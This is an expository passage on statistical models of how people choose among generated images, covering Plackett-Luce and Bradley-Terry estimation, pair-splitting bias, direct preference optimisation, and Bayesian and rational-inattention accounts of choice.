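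The model can hold even if people don't pick repeatedly. Khetan and Oh (2016), in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, give two equivalent descriptions. In one, the user sorts all the images by utility (the reward plus independent Gumbel noise). In the other, the images are ranked by the order in which they finish a race. Each image's finishing time follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/v(x), which is 0.37 for A and 2.72 for D. With exponential times, the time already elapsed has no effect on the time still to go. After A finishes, the remaining times for B, C and D therefore have the same distributions as at the start, so the same formula applies at every stage.

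### One formula, several names

A single pick from K images is the first stage of the Plackett-Luce model, and with K = 2 the whole model is the Bradley-Terry model. Economists, such as de Palma and Kilani, call the formula for this first stage multinomial logit. Machine-learning papers often call it softmax choice, after the function that exponentiates a list of numbers and divides each result by the sum of the results. Other papers call it generalised Bradley-Terry. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) uses "rank-ordered logit" for the version of the full ranking model in which each option's score is a linear function of measured variables.

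These names don't always show what kind of data a study has. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) uses the name Plackett-Luce for both the single-pick formula and the ranking formula. A study described as using a Plackett-Luce model may therefore have only single picks, which provide no evidence about how people would rank the other images.

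### The same weights at every stage

The Plackett-Luce model combines two assumptions, which Han and Xu (2023) separate in *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett-Luce model*. The first is that single picks from different sets obey Luce's choice axiom. The second is that a ranking consists of successive picks from whatever images remain, with the same probabilities as if those images were the whole set. The axiom doesn't imply the second assumption, because someone who has just picked A might not pick next from B, C and D as if they had seen only those three.

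The second assumption can fail while the first holds. Suppose a user chooses the favourite carefully and then rushes, so that the later stages behave as if every reward were half as large. The first pick still follows the K-way rule exactly, but the probability of the ranking A, B, C, D falls from 0.189 to 0.131, and C comes above D in 64.8% of rankings instead of 73.1%. An analyst who estimated the reward gap between C and D from that percentage would get 0.61 instead of 1. A user could also pick the first image for its fidelity to the prompt and rank the others by style, and then no single set of weights would describe both stages.

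Real rankings don't always fit the Plackett-Luce model. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues tested estimation methods on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi and attributed some of their disappointing results to the model's poor fit to these data. The poor fit doesn't show which of the two assumptions failed.

A wrong model can still be useful when data are scarce. *Generalized Engression Models* simulated rankings of four items from a Plackett-Luce model with nonlinear scores. With 500 rankings, a Plackett-Luce model that assumed linear scores did better than a more flexible alternative. The two were close at 2,000, and the flexible model was ahead on all four measures at 10,000.

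### Ranking from the worst up

A user could also build a ranking from the bottom, by repeatedly discarding the worst image. The natural model applies Luce's rule to each discard, with weights 1/v(x), so that a good image is unlikely to be discarded early. For a pair, this gives the same probabilities as before, since discarding one image means keeping the other.

For three images, ranking from worst to best gives a different model than ranking from best to worst. Let A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1. If the user picks the best image first, the order A, B, C has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.333. If the user discards the worst image first, the weights are 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The user then discards C with probability 6/11 and B next with probability 3/5, so the same order has probability 6/11 × 3/5 = 0.327.

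That difference is small, but the two models differ more on single picks. With the rewards of the running example, A is the user's favourite of the four images with probability 0.474 under the best-first model and 0.532 under the worst-first model, even though both models predict the same result for every pair. If the pair probabilities were known, about 580 picks from this set would give an 80% chance of telling the models apart.

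Luce and Patrick Suppes showed in 1965, as de Palma and Kilani report, that with three or more options the best-first and worst-first models can both hold only if all options are equally likely to be chosen. De Palma and Kilani's own proof makes a weaker assumption than the original, that best and worst choices come from the same distribution of rankings. For three images, the two models agree on how often image x comes last only if v(x)² = v(y) × v(z). In the running example, this is true of B because its reward is exactly halfway between those of A and C. It can be true of all three images only if their weights are equal.

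The worst-first model is also a random utility model, but with the Gumbel noise flipped so that the long tail is on the low side. An image then sometimes seems much worse to the user than its reward implies, but rarely much better. This seems plausible for generated images, where a user may notice a sixth finger, but testing it would require comparing the two models on real picks.

### What one pick reveals

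If the user picks A from the four images, the analyst learns that the user ranks A above B, C and D, but not how they would order those three. Six of the 24 possible rankings have A first, and their probabilities add up to 0.474, the probability that the user picks A.

Picks from a larger set still contain information about pairs. Since Luce's choice axiom keeps the odds between any two images a and b the same in every candidate set, the picks that go to either of them divide as they would in a direct comparison:

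P(a | a or b picked) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

In 1,000 picks from the running example, we would expect about 474 for A, 287 for B, 174 for C and 64 for D. A gets 62.2% of the 761 picks that go to A or B.

The same reasoning applies to full rankings. The first time the user picks either a or b, the pick is a with probability v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)), regardless of the earlier picks. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) therefore gives the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that one option comes above another in a Plackett-Luce ranking.

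### Splitting a pick into pairs

Many programs for estimating rewards accept only pairs, so analysts often split a pick from K images into K − 1 pairs, with the picked image beating a different image in each. If the images are A, B, C and D, a pick of A becomes "A beats B", "A beats C" and "A beats D". A pick of C produces no comparison between A and B.

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to estimate rewards, finds the rewards that make the observed choices most probable. An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. Splitting picks into pairs gives consistent estimates whenever the K-way rule holds, because each pair's record has the right long-run proportions. If all the picks come from one candidate set, the split data give exactly the same estimates as the K-way rule. With the counts above, both methods put the gap between A and B at ln(474 / 287), or 0.50.

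However, the error bars come out too small if an analyst treats the pairs as independent. Splitting turns 1,000 picks into 3,000 pairs, but the three pairs from one pick always have the same winner, so they are not independent. The standard error for the gap between A and B comes out as 0.061, when the correct figure is 0.075. For the gap between A and D, it comes out as 0.087 instead of 0.133, and a nominal 95% confidence interval would contain the true gap only about 80% of the time.

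If the images are equally good, one pick from K provides as much information about their rewards as 2(K − 1)/K independent comparisons of random pairs from the set. For four images, that is 1.5 comparisons, while splitting the pick produces three pairs. For the 24 images of Midjourney's draft mode, it is 1.92 comparisons, while splitting produces 23 pairs. The analyst can avoid the problem by fitting the K-way rule directly, or by estimating the error by resampling whole picks instead of individual pairs.

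A full ranking of four equally good images gives as much information as about 3.8 independent comparisons, compared with 1.5 for a single pick. Han and Xu show that standard errors shrink as people report more of the top places, but that calculating them takes more computation. The calculation for a complete ranking involves every possible order, so they avoided it for horse races with up to 14 runners. Four images have only 24 possible orders, so the calculation is manageable.

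Zhu and colleagues compare the two approaches for full rankings, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Their example of splitting is the language model InstructGPT, for which OpenAI learned a reward from rankings split into all K(K − 1)/2 pairs. They prove that the estimates from both approaches converge to the true weights, but that those from the full ranking formula have a smaller variance in large samples. With four equally good images, splitting requires about 6% more rankings for the same precision, and with 24 it requires about 22% more. With single picks, splitting loses no precision in large samples if the sets are the same size and the images are equally good.

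### Splittings that bias the estimates

Some ways of choosing pairs from a ranking give the wrong answer however much data there is. Azari Soufiani and colleagues show that, for full rankings, using all pairs is consistent, as is using only pairs that include one of the top k places. Using only neighbours in the ranking (first against second, second against third, and so on) is inconsistent unless all the options have equal weights.

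The bias is easy to calculate when A, B and C have weights 3, 2 and 1. The table also includes pairing only the first image with the last, which is tempting for someone who wants clear-cut training examples.

| Pair | True odds | Neighbours only | First and last only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.50 | 1.37 | 2.00 |
| B over C | 2.00 | 1.79 | 2.50 |
| A over C | 3.00 | 2.27 | 5.00 |

Selecting neighbours favours the rankings in which the two images were ranked close together, so it makes the gaps look too small. Selecting the first and last images makes them look too large. In simulations with up to 1,000 rankings, Azari Soufiani and colleagues found that using all pairs was about as accurate as an established maximum-likelihood algorithm and much faster. Using neighbours was faster still but less accurate.

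Khetan and Oh restate the general condition. An analyst who pairs the image in some position with any image below it must pair it with all the images below it and weight those pairs equally. For a single pick, this means pairing the picked image with every image the user rejected. Pairing it with one rejected image at random is also consistent, but wastes data. Pairing it with only the strongest rejected image gives badly wrong results. In the running example, a pick of A would then produce only "A beats B" and a pick of D would produce only "D beats A", so D would win every recorded comparison with A.

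A similar problem arises when a user keeps two images from a grid, as Midjourney users can. Suppose they keep A and B, and nobody records which they preferred. Khetan and Oh's rule doesn't allow splitting this choice into pairs in which A and B each beat C and D. The rule allows pairs only from an image whose position in the ranking is known, with every other image known to be above or below it, and no image here has a known position. If users always kept their top two, splitting the data this way would mean that A won 66.3% of its decided comparisons with B instead of 62.2%, and that its odds over D were about 10 instead of 7.4.

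The correct likelihood adds up the probabilities of all the orders that fit the observation. For A and B, A then B has probability 0.259 and B then A has probability 0.191, so the likelihood is 0.450. The sum is easy to compute for two images, but the number of orders grows quickly as a user keeps more.

### Comparisons have to connect the images

Maximum likelihood can estimate the rewards of a group of images only if the data connect them. The connections form a graph with a point for each image and a line between any two that appeared in the same candidate set. If the graph has separate pieces, adding a constant to all the rewards in one piece doesn't change the probability of the users' choices, so the data can't determine how rewards in different pieces compare.

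A connected drawing doesn't guarantee finite estimates. Azari Soufiani and colleagues cite L. R. Ford Jr.'s result that a unique maximum-likelihood estimate exists if and only if a chain of wins leads from every image to every other. If users never pick D, no such chain leads from D to the others, and D's estimated reward falls without limit. In the running example, there is a 27% chance that users never pick D in 20 picks.

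Picks of generated images usually fail both conditions, because each image appears in only one candidate set and only one user picks from it. Such data can't be used to estimate a separate reward for every image, but they can be used to estimate a reward function whose parameters apply to all images, like the feature weights that Zhu and colleagues assume. A pick between two images of castles then helps to estimate the reward of a third that no user has seen. But the features must vary within the candidate sets. If all four images for each prompt have the same style, users' picks provide no information about how much they value style.

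Limited coverage also matters when someone uses the estimates to choose an image. Zhu and colleagues construct cases in which choosing the option with the highest estimated reward gives poor results no matter how much data there is, because the data barely cover some options. They correct this with a pessimistic estimate that lowers the estimated reward of options with little data.

Consistency also requires a reward function flexible enough to match the true rewards. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) use rankings to combine several automatic scores that take little compute into one reward, which then steers a generative model. They fit this reward by Plackett-Luce maximum likelihood, and point out that even with unlimited data, the fitted reward for a given set of scores may not equal the average true reward of the images with those scores.

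This happens because the probability of winning isn't a straight-line function of reward. Suppose two kinds of image get identical scores and are equally common, but one has a true reward of 3 and the other of −1. Against an image with a reward of 0, they win with probabilities 0.953 and 0.269. An analyst who can't tell them apart sees an overall win rate of 0.611 and infers a reward of 0.45, although their average reward is 1.

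### Rankings in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation trains a generative model on people's choices without first fitting a separate reward function. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models, applying the Bradley-Terry model to pairs of answers. An appendix extends it to Plackett-Luce rankings.

Their derivation starts from a common training goal, which is to make the average reward high while keeping the model close to its starting version. A positive number β sets the penalty for moving away. For a given prompt, let π(x) be the probability that the trained model produces output x, and π₀(x) the probability for the starting model. The best possible trained model is

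π(x) = π₀(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x) = β ln(π(x) / π₀(x)) + β ln Z.

Z is very hard to calculate, because it is a sum over everything the model could produce. But it is the same for every candidate from one prompt, and adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the probability of any ranking. So the analyst can drop Z and use the choice weight

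v(x) = (π(x) / π₀(x))^β.

Putting these weights into the Plackett-Luce formula gives the probability of a ranking in terms of only the two models. Training adjusts π to maximise the probability of the rankings people gave, or equivalently to minimise its negative logarithm. For K = 2, this is the original method for pairs. For a single pick from K, only the first factor of the formula remains, so the method can use the pick directly without splitting it into pairs.

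The exponent β determines how strongly the trained model favours the outputs people like. Suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often, and people pick A over B with odds of 1.649 to 1. With β = 1, the trained model that fits these choices produces A 1.649 times as often as B. With β = 0.5 the ratio is 2.718, and with β = 0.1 it is 148. When β is small, a mild preference among users can make B almost disappear from the trained model's output, even if the Plackett-Luce model describes their choices perfectly.

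Without Z, the Plackett-Luce formula constrains only how the model divides probability among the candidates people ranked. If training halves the probabilities of all four candidates, their choice weights all shrink by the same factor and the ranking is exactly as probable as before. A model can therefore fit every ranking and still move probability to outputs that nobody has judged.

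## The rational Bayesian chooser

Ferbach and colleagues describe the person picking from the grid as a rational Bayesian, although the proof of the K-way rule from Luce's choice axiom doesn't involve the chooser's beliefs. A rational Bayesian, in the usual sense, revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the highest expected value. It isn't obvious why such a person would ever pick D, the worst image in the running example, let alone 6% of the time.

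### Where the phrase comes from

Ferbach and colleagues cite early work by Luce and the psychologist Roger Shepard for the idea, along with a recent paper on training language models, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023). Dumoulin and colleagues call it a common assumption that rational Bayesian subjects choose according to an implicit preference distribution, p*(x). This is a probability distribution over everything the model could produce, and a person prefers x to y with probability p*(x) / (p*(x) + p*(y)). The formula is the Bradley-Terry model with p*(x) as the choice weight. Dumoulin and colleagues consider this a reasonable hypothesis, but add that the correct assumption about how people choose is "essentially an empirical question". They cite two psychology papers for the Bayesian part.

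The older of these is *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), by Sanborn and Griffiths. It analyses a task with a right answer, in which someone sees two objects, knows that one belongs to a certain category, and has to say which. A "rational Bayesian learner" can work out the probability that each object is the right one. Sanborn and Griffiths then separately assume that people choose each object with that probability. They describe this behaviour, called probability matching, as common, but note that people sometimes choose more consistently than that.

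By 2024, the term "rational Bayesian" had come to include the assumption about behaviour. The question had also changed from which object belongs to a category to which image a person prefers.

### Fish, stick figures and generated images

Sanborn and Griffiths wanted the formula because it lets a person carry out one step of an algorithm. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods sample from a distribution p that is hard to sample from directly. The computer keeps a current object x, proposes a changed version x*, and accepts or rejects it at random. Under A. A. Barker's 1965 rule, the probability of accepting x* is p(x*) / (p(x*) + p(x)). If people's choices between two objects follow the same formula, a person can make this decision instead of the computer. In the long run, each object will then be the current one in proportion to its probability under the distribution in the person's head.

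If the objects are A, B, C and D and every proposal is equally likely, a person who follows the Bradley-Terry model would have A as the current image 47.4% of the time and D 6.4% of the time. These are the shares the K-way rule predicts, but the person only ever chooses between two images. The method would therefore work even if people broke the K-way rule when shown four images at once, so its success is not evidence for that rule.

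Sanborn and Griffiths first tried the method on a category they had taught participants. Participants learned to tell ocean fish from fish-farm fish by their height. Ocean fish could have any height from 2.63 to 5.76 cm with equal probability. The heights of farm fish followed a bell curve with an average of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and a standard deviation of 1.3 or 3.1 mm, depending on the group. Participants then saw two fish at a time and said which one came from the farm. Neither actually did, since one was the current fish and the other was the computer's proposal.

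Of the 50 participants, 40 gave usable results. The fish they chose were taller on average if they had learned about taller farm fish (p < 0.001), and varied more if the farm fish had varied more (p < 0.05). The averages were about right, but the spread was too large. Eight of the other ten participants were excluded because their sequences of choices, which started from different heights, never crossed. The researchers took this to mean that the sequences hadn't settled, so the results describe people for whom the method worked.

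A later paper by Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin, *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2010), compares three wordings of the question. Twelve people said which fish came from the farm, twelve said which was the better example of a farm fish, and twelve said which was more likely to have come from the farm. Neither the average nor the spread differed significantly from the training for any wording, although twelve people per wording are too few to rule out a modest difference.

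The spread depends on how sharply people choose. If they choose in proportion to p(x)^γ, where γ is the sharpness, the method samples from p(x)^γ instead of p(x), which divides the standard deviation of a bell curve by the square root of γ. Matching corresponds to γ = 1. With γ = 2, the standard deviation of 3.9 mm in this experiment would have shrunk to 2.8 mm. The correct spread therefore suggests that people came close to matching, but errors in judging heights would widen the spread and could hide a larger γ.

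The same experiment ended with a block in which participants saw one fish at a time and said whether it was more likely to come from the farm or the ocean. Sanborn and colleagues predicted these answers from each person's earlier choices, assuming that people always name the likelier source. The predictions were right 69% of the time. If participants had matched the probabilities they were trained on, accurate predictions of the likelier source would have been right about 75% of the time. For the 40 participants with the four different farms, the predictions were right 75% of the time, compared with about 84% under matching. So people were a little less consistent than matching would imply, and much less consistent than someone who always gives the likelier answer. Misjudged heights and errors in the predictions could explain part of both gaps.

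The researchers also applied the method to giraffes, horses, cats and dogs, drawn as stick figures with nine adjustable measurements. Eight people made 999 choices for each animal, and the average figures tended to look like the right animal.

In *Capturing human category representations by sampling in deep feature spaces* (2018), Peterson, Suchow and colleagues replaced the drawings with images from a generator. The computer changed the numbers from which the generator makes an image, and people chose the better example of a category. Fifty people made over 3,200 choices about male, female, happy and sad faces. Then 650 people made 41,600 choices about ten categories, such as bottles, birds and landscapes, using a generator trained on 1.2 million photographs. Each person made only 64 choices and continued from where the previous person had stopped, so the resulting distributions describe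 a group rather than an individual.

To test the results, Peterson and colleagues collected about 500 photographs per category from Flickr and assigned each one to the category with the nearest average image. For the two groups of five categories, this was right 37% and 42% of the time, compared with 30% and 26% using averages from an older method that shows people unrelated random images. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy with the new averages was very uneven, at 77% for people and 1% for fish. The overall results show that pairwise choices between generated images contain usable information about categories. They are only a weak test of the formula, because the method would still drift towards good examples under other rules that make the better example win more often.

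None of these experiments had people choose the image they liked best. A person's favourite picture of a castle can be quite different from a good example of a castle. Researchers have since used *Markov chain Monte Carlo with people* to study something somewhat closer to liking. *Gibbs sampling with people* (2021) lists the pleasantness of a musical chord among the method's uses.

### From Bayes' rule to K candidates

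Sanborn and Griffiths derive their formula for two objects. The same argument works for K images if we make these assumptions:

- The chooser has a preference distribution p*(x), which they treat as the distribution of images that are what they wanted.
- Exactly one of the K candidates comes from p*.
- The other candidates come from a common background distribution g(x), independently of one another.
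- Before looking, the chooser considers each candidate equally likely to be the one from p*.
- The chooser picks each candidate with the probability that it is the one from p*, given all K images.

Let h_k be the hypothesis that image x_k comes from p*. Under this hypothesis, the probability of the whole candidate set is

P(x1, …, xK | h_k) = p*(x_k) × (product of g(x_j) over all j except k).

Multiplying and dividing by g(x_k) turns this into

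P(x1, …, xK | h_k) = (p*(x_k) / g(x_k)) × (product of g(x_j) over all j).

The product at the end is now the same for every hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, the probability of h_k given the images (its posterior) is its share of the total, so the product cancels, and so do the equal prior probabilities:

P(h_k | x1, …, xK) = (p*(x_k) / g(x_k)) / (sum of p*(x_j) / g(x_j) over all j).

If the background is uniform, g cancels as well. A chooser who matches the posterior then follows the K-way rule with choice weight p*(x), so the reward is ln p*(x) plus a constant.

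If the background isn't uniform, the K-way rule still holds, but the choice weight is p*(x) / g(x). Suppose p* is proportional to the weights in the running example, and images like A are twice as common in the background as the others. This halves A's weight and lowers its pick probability from 0.474 to 0.311. B becomes the most likely pick, at 0.377. The chooser discounts A because it could easily have come from the background.

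In the fish experiments, the background was uniform over the range of training heights. Sanborn and Griffiths also point out that a smooth background has nearly the same density at two slightly different objects. Neither point applies well to a grid of four different pictures, where the natural background is the generator's own output and some compositions are far more common than others. On this account, a person's odds of choosing one of two images over the other would change if they believed a different generator had made them, even if their taste stayed the same.

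The K-way rule also requires the candidates to be independent. Suppose the candidates are three blue castles and a red one, all equally probable under p*. Half the time the background images all share one colour, blue or red with equal chance, and otherwise each is independently blue or red with equal chance. If the red castle came from p*, the background produced three blue castles, which has probability 0.3125. If a particular blue castle came from p*, the background produced two blue castles and a red one in particular positions, which has probability 0.0625. A Bayesian who knows that the generator repeats itself in this way gives the red castle a posterior of 0.3125 / (0.3125 + 3 × 0.0625) = 0.625, whereas the K-way rule gives 0.25.

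The strangest assumption is that exactly one candidate comes from p*. Midjourney users don't believe that exactly one of the four images is good. They may find three usable, or none. Sanborn and colleagues admit that their question can confuse people when both objects fit the category well or neither does, so they also asked which object was the better example. For that question, they calculate how much evidence each object provides for the category compared with other categories, then apply the Luce rule to these numbers. So in the version closest to picking a favourite, they assume the Luce rule rather than derive it from Bayes' rule.

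### The cost of matching

Suppose all these assumptions hold and the posteriors for A, B, C and D are the pick probabilities from the running example. Someone who picks A every time is right 47.4% of the time. Someone who matches picks A with probability 0.474 and is right in 47.4% of those cases, picks B with probability 0.287 and is right in 28.7% of those, and so on. Their overall success rate is

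0.474² + 0.287² + 0.174² + 0.064² = 0.342.

Picking at random would give 25%, so the matcher gets less than half of the possible improvement. No other mixture of picks does better than always picking A, since a mixture's success rate is an average of the four posteriors. Sanborn and colleagues likewise say that in their task, if a correct answer earns more than a wrong one, the optimal solution is to choose the likelier object every time.

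Bayes' rule therefore can't produce the K-way rule. It gives the posteriors, and a chooser who used them rationally would pick A over B in every comparison, not in 62% of them.

If picking pictures is a matter of taste with no right answer, p* describes the chooser's taste and not the origin of one candidate. The chooser then has no hidden fact to infer, so Bayes' rule does not apply. The lack of a right answer therefore does not show that matching is harmless for a Bayesian chooser.

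Sanborn and colleagues offer two justifications for the ratio formula. One is that people compare the log odds of the two objects with a threshold that varies from one choice to the next. The other is that people perceive log probabilities with Gumbel noise and choose the object with the higher perceived value, which is the random utility model with ln p*(x) as the reward. Either could be true, but in both cases the randomness comes from noise in the chooser, not from Bayesian reasoning. Sanborn and colleagues also report that the formula fits choices between two stimuli well but "does not seem to scale with additional alternatives", which is a serious caveat for applying it to a grid of four images.

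### Choosing from a few mental samples

A better defence of matching is that working out the posterior takes effort. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in *One and Done?* (2014) that people may decide by drawing a few samples from their beliefs, and that drawing very few can be the best policy if each one takes time. On this account, a user would guess which of the four images is the right one, perhaps several times, and pick their most frequent guess.

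With a single sample, this is exactly probability matching. The table assumes that the chooser breaks ties at random, so two samples give the same choice probabilities as one. The probabilities first change with a third sample.

| Mental samples | Picks A from all four | Right | Odds of A over B as a pair | Odds of A over B among four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0.474 | 34.2% | 1.65 | 1.65 |
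| 3 | 0.537 | 36.1% | 2.13 | 1.97 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 47.4% | A always wins | A always wins |

Tripling the number of samples raises the success rate by only two percentage points, so stopping after one can be sensible. But the K-way rule is exact only for someone who stops after one or two samples. With three, the odds of A over B depend on whether C and D are present, which violates Luce's choice axiom. It also isn't clear that people need to save effort when they can look at four pictures for as long as they like.

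### Paying for information

Rational inattention is an economic theory in which people decide how much to find out before they act. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) derives a version of the K-way rule from this theory without assuming that anyone matches probabilities. The chooser is a Bayesian who doesn't know how good each option is and can learn more with effort. After learning, the chooser always takes the option with the highest expected reward. The choices look random to an observer because what the chooser notices varies.

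The unknown rewards in a grid of images could depend on details that a user has to look for, such as the number of fingers on a hand. Let s be a possible grid with prior probability G(s), and let r_k(s) be the reward of the image in position k. The cost of information is a positive number λ times the mutual information between the grid and what the chooser learns, which measures how much learning it reduces the chooser's uncertainty about the grid.

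It would be wasteful to pay for details that make no difference to the pick, so an efficient chooser learns only which image to pick. Matějka and McKay can therefore leave the details out and work directly with P(k | s), the probability of picking position k from grid s. Let Q(k) be the average of P(k | s) over all possible grids, weighted by G(s). The chooser maximises

sum over s of G(s) × sum over k of P(k | s) × [r_k(s) − λ ln(P(k | s) / Q(k))].

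The logarithm is the information cost. It is zero on average if the chooser picks without looking, because P(k | s) then equals Q(k) for every grid. At the optimum, the chooser can't gain by moving a little probability from one position to another. Changing P(k | s) also changes Q(k), but the extra terms cancel, and the condition is that

r_k(s) − λ ln(P(k | s) / Q(k))

has the same value for every position the chooser might pick. Solving for P(k | s) and making the probabilities sum to 1 gives

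P(k | s) = Q(k) e^(r_k(s)/λ) / (sum of Q(j) e^(r_j(s)/λ) over all j).

This is the K-way rule with two additions, the choice sharpness 1/λ and the factor Q(k). When information is easier to get, λ is smaller and people pick the best image more reliably. In the running example, A's share is 0.657 if λ = 0.5, 0.474 if λ = 1 and 0.363 if λ = 2. Q(k) raises the probability of choosing positions that seemed promising before the chooser looked.

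Q(k) drops out if the options are exchangeable in advance, meaning shuffling the positions wouldn't change the chooser's prior beliefs. Candidates that a generator produces independently for one prompt meet this condition, because each position has the same distribution of possible images and the image in one position provides no information about the others. The chooser has no reason to favour any position, so every Q(k) can be 1/K, and the formula becomes the plain K-way rule. The chooser can still find large differences between the images after examining them. Ferbach and colleagues assume independent candidates of this kind, so this theory supports their formula better than the theory they cite.

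The condition applies to everything the chooser knows before spending effort on information, including what they see at a glance. If a user can tell immediately that three castles are the same blue castle, the grid is no longer exchangeable and Q(k) returns. Q(k) would also return if the user habitually expected the best image in the top-left corner. Matějka and McKay prove that the chooser ignores duplicates they know to be equally good. If the blue and red designs seemed equally promising, the red castle would therefore compete with one blue castle instead of three, which is what Debreu thought should happen. Matějka and McKay also show that adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen, which no random utility model allows.

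The exponential form also depends on how the theory measures the cost of information. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a given prior, other cost functions can produce the choice probabilities of any additive random utility model. A different cost function could therefore lead to Thurstone's normal curve instead. The mutual-information cost is convenient and standard in this theory, but Bayesian reasoning doesn't require it.

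### A Bayesian who breaks the axiom

Another Bayesian model leads to the opposite conclusion about context. Natenzon (2019), in *Random Choice and Learning*, treats people as imperfectly informed Bayesians who find some options easier to compare than others. In his model, the Bayesian probit, the chooser gets a noisy signal about each option, with normally distributed errors that can be correlated. If two images share a composition, whatever makes one hard to judge affects the other in the same way, so the errors mostly cancel when the chooser compares them. The chooser can then be sure which image is better without knowing whether either is good.

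A simple example shows how this breaks the axiom. Suppose a user can't tell which of A and B is better, and so picks each half the time. The generator then adds C, which has the same composition as B but a mangled hand. The user still can't compare A with B or C, but B is obviously better than C. Three of the six possible orders put B above C: A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A. If the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, these three orders are equally likely, so B is best with probability 2/3 and A with probability 1/3.

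A user who maximises now picks B every time, and one who matches picks it two-thirds of the time. Nobody picks C, but adding it makes B more popular. This is an attraction effect strong enough to violate regularity. Natenzon shows that his model also accommodates the compromise effect. Two images with the same composition probably share some of their quality, which would make beating C weaker evidence in B's favour. But it would still be evidence, so a maximiser with nothing else to go on would still choose B.

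Female túngara frogs choose mates by their calls, and they often switch their preference between two calls after hearing a third, unattractive one, as Science News reports in *Decoy switches frogs' mating call preference*. The biologists who ran the experiment interpreted this as incompatible with rational choice. Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on “Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs”*, replied that the frogs could be rational if some pairs of calls are easier to compare than others. In the 2019 paper, he uses the frog data to illustrate how the Bayesian probit can outperform random utility models. Some advantage is to be expected on data that violate regularity, so this only shows that a Bayesian chooser could behave like the frogs.

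Natenzon's chooser and Matějka and McKay's are both Bayesians with limited information, and both may see no difference between the options beforehand. In Matějka and McKay's rational inattention model, the chooser decides what to learn, and the mutual-information cost doesn't make similar images easier to compare. Natenzon's model takes the signals as given and assumes that similar images are easier to compare. His assumption seems more realistic for a grid with near-copies, because a flaw stands out against an almost identical image without it. If the four images have little in common, there may be no easy pair to compare, and the K-way rule could be a decent approximation.

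A researcher would need choices from sets of different sizes to tell these cases apart. *Bayesian Probit Random Choice Model under Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Natenzon and Pelenis, 2014) proposes estimating the Bayesian model from such data, allowing for correlated errors and prior beliefs.

### When some differences are harder to see

If the cost of information varies from pair to pair, even the Bradley-Terry model can fail. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies people who compare the outputs of AI systems with limited attention, and assumes that the log odds of x over y are

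η + β × (r(x) − r(y)).

Here r is the reward that the person would assign after considering everything relevant, and β is an attention multiplier, which is larger if the difference between x and y is easy to notice. The term η covers influences unrelated to the reward, such as the order of the options. Both η and β can differ between pairs. Rational inattention motivates this formula, with β as 1/λ, but Xing presents it as a simplified model and doesn't derive it from the theory in general.

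A comparison can be close to 50–50 because the images are almost equally good, or because one is much better in a way that people rarely notice. With full attention (β = 1), a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better image win 52.5% of the time. A gap of 2 gives the same result if β is 0.05. An analyst who fits the Bradley-Terry model will infer a gap of 0.1 in both cases.

If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, limited attention only rescales the rewards. If β varies, the odds around a loop generally no longer multiply to 1, so no set of rewards fits exactly. Xing gives an example in which the best fit puts two items in the wrong order, even though the better item in every pair wins most of the time. The running example can show the same thing. Suppose B and C share a composition, so their difference is obvious, while A looks so different from C that people struggle to compare them.

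| Pair | True reward gap | Attention multiplier β | Log odds | First image wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| B against C | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 92.4% |
| A against C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

After 100 judgments of each pair, we expect A to have about 124 wins and B about 130, because B beats C so often. When every pair is judged equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks images by their total wins, so it puts B above A by a reward gap of about 0.08 and predicts that B wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with A. More data would make the analyst more confident in this wrong order.

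A more flexible model wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Xing proves that choices alone can't separate reward, attention and the other influences without further assumptions, because different combinations of them produce the same choice probabilities. Even to learn only which of two options is better, an analyst needs a number of judgments proportional to 1/β², so halving people's attention quadruples the number required.

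Xing also finds that votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, contain more cyclic preference than sampling noise would explain. Uneven attention could produce these cycles, but so could differences in voters' tastes or in the questions they asked. A dataset of perceptual comparisons provides more direct evidence. The steepness of the curve relating choices to true differences varied sixfold between people, and response times contained information about the size of the difference that the choices alone didn't. Recording how long users take to pick an image might therefore help to distinguish close comparisons from hard ones.

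### Is Bayesian rationality necessary or sufficient?

Bayesian rationality alone doesn't imply the K-way rule. A Bayesian who has worked out the posteriors always picks the image with the highest posterior probability, and Natenzon's Bayesian changes the odds between two images when a third is added. Getting the rule requires a further assumption, such as that the chooser stops after one mental sample, or that the chooser faces a penalty on mutual information and has a prior that treats all the candidates alike.

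People also don't have to be rational Bayesians to follow the rule. Someone whose impressions vary with independent Gumbel noise follows it exactly, even if they have no beliefs about where the images came from.

A good fit to the K-way rule can't show that people are Bayesian, because an analyst can always describe the picks that way afterwards. For any finite collection of images, the analyst can divide each choice weight by the total, call the result p*, and assume a uniform background. The pick probabilities then equal the posterior probabilities by construction. Calling the chooser a rational Bayesian adds no predictions about picks beyond those already derived from the rewards.

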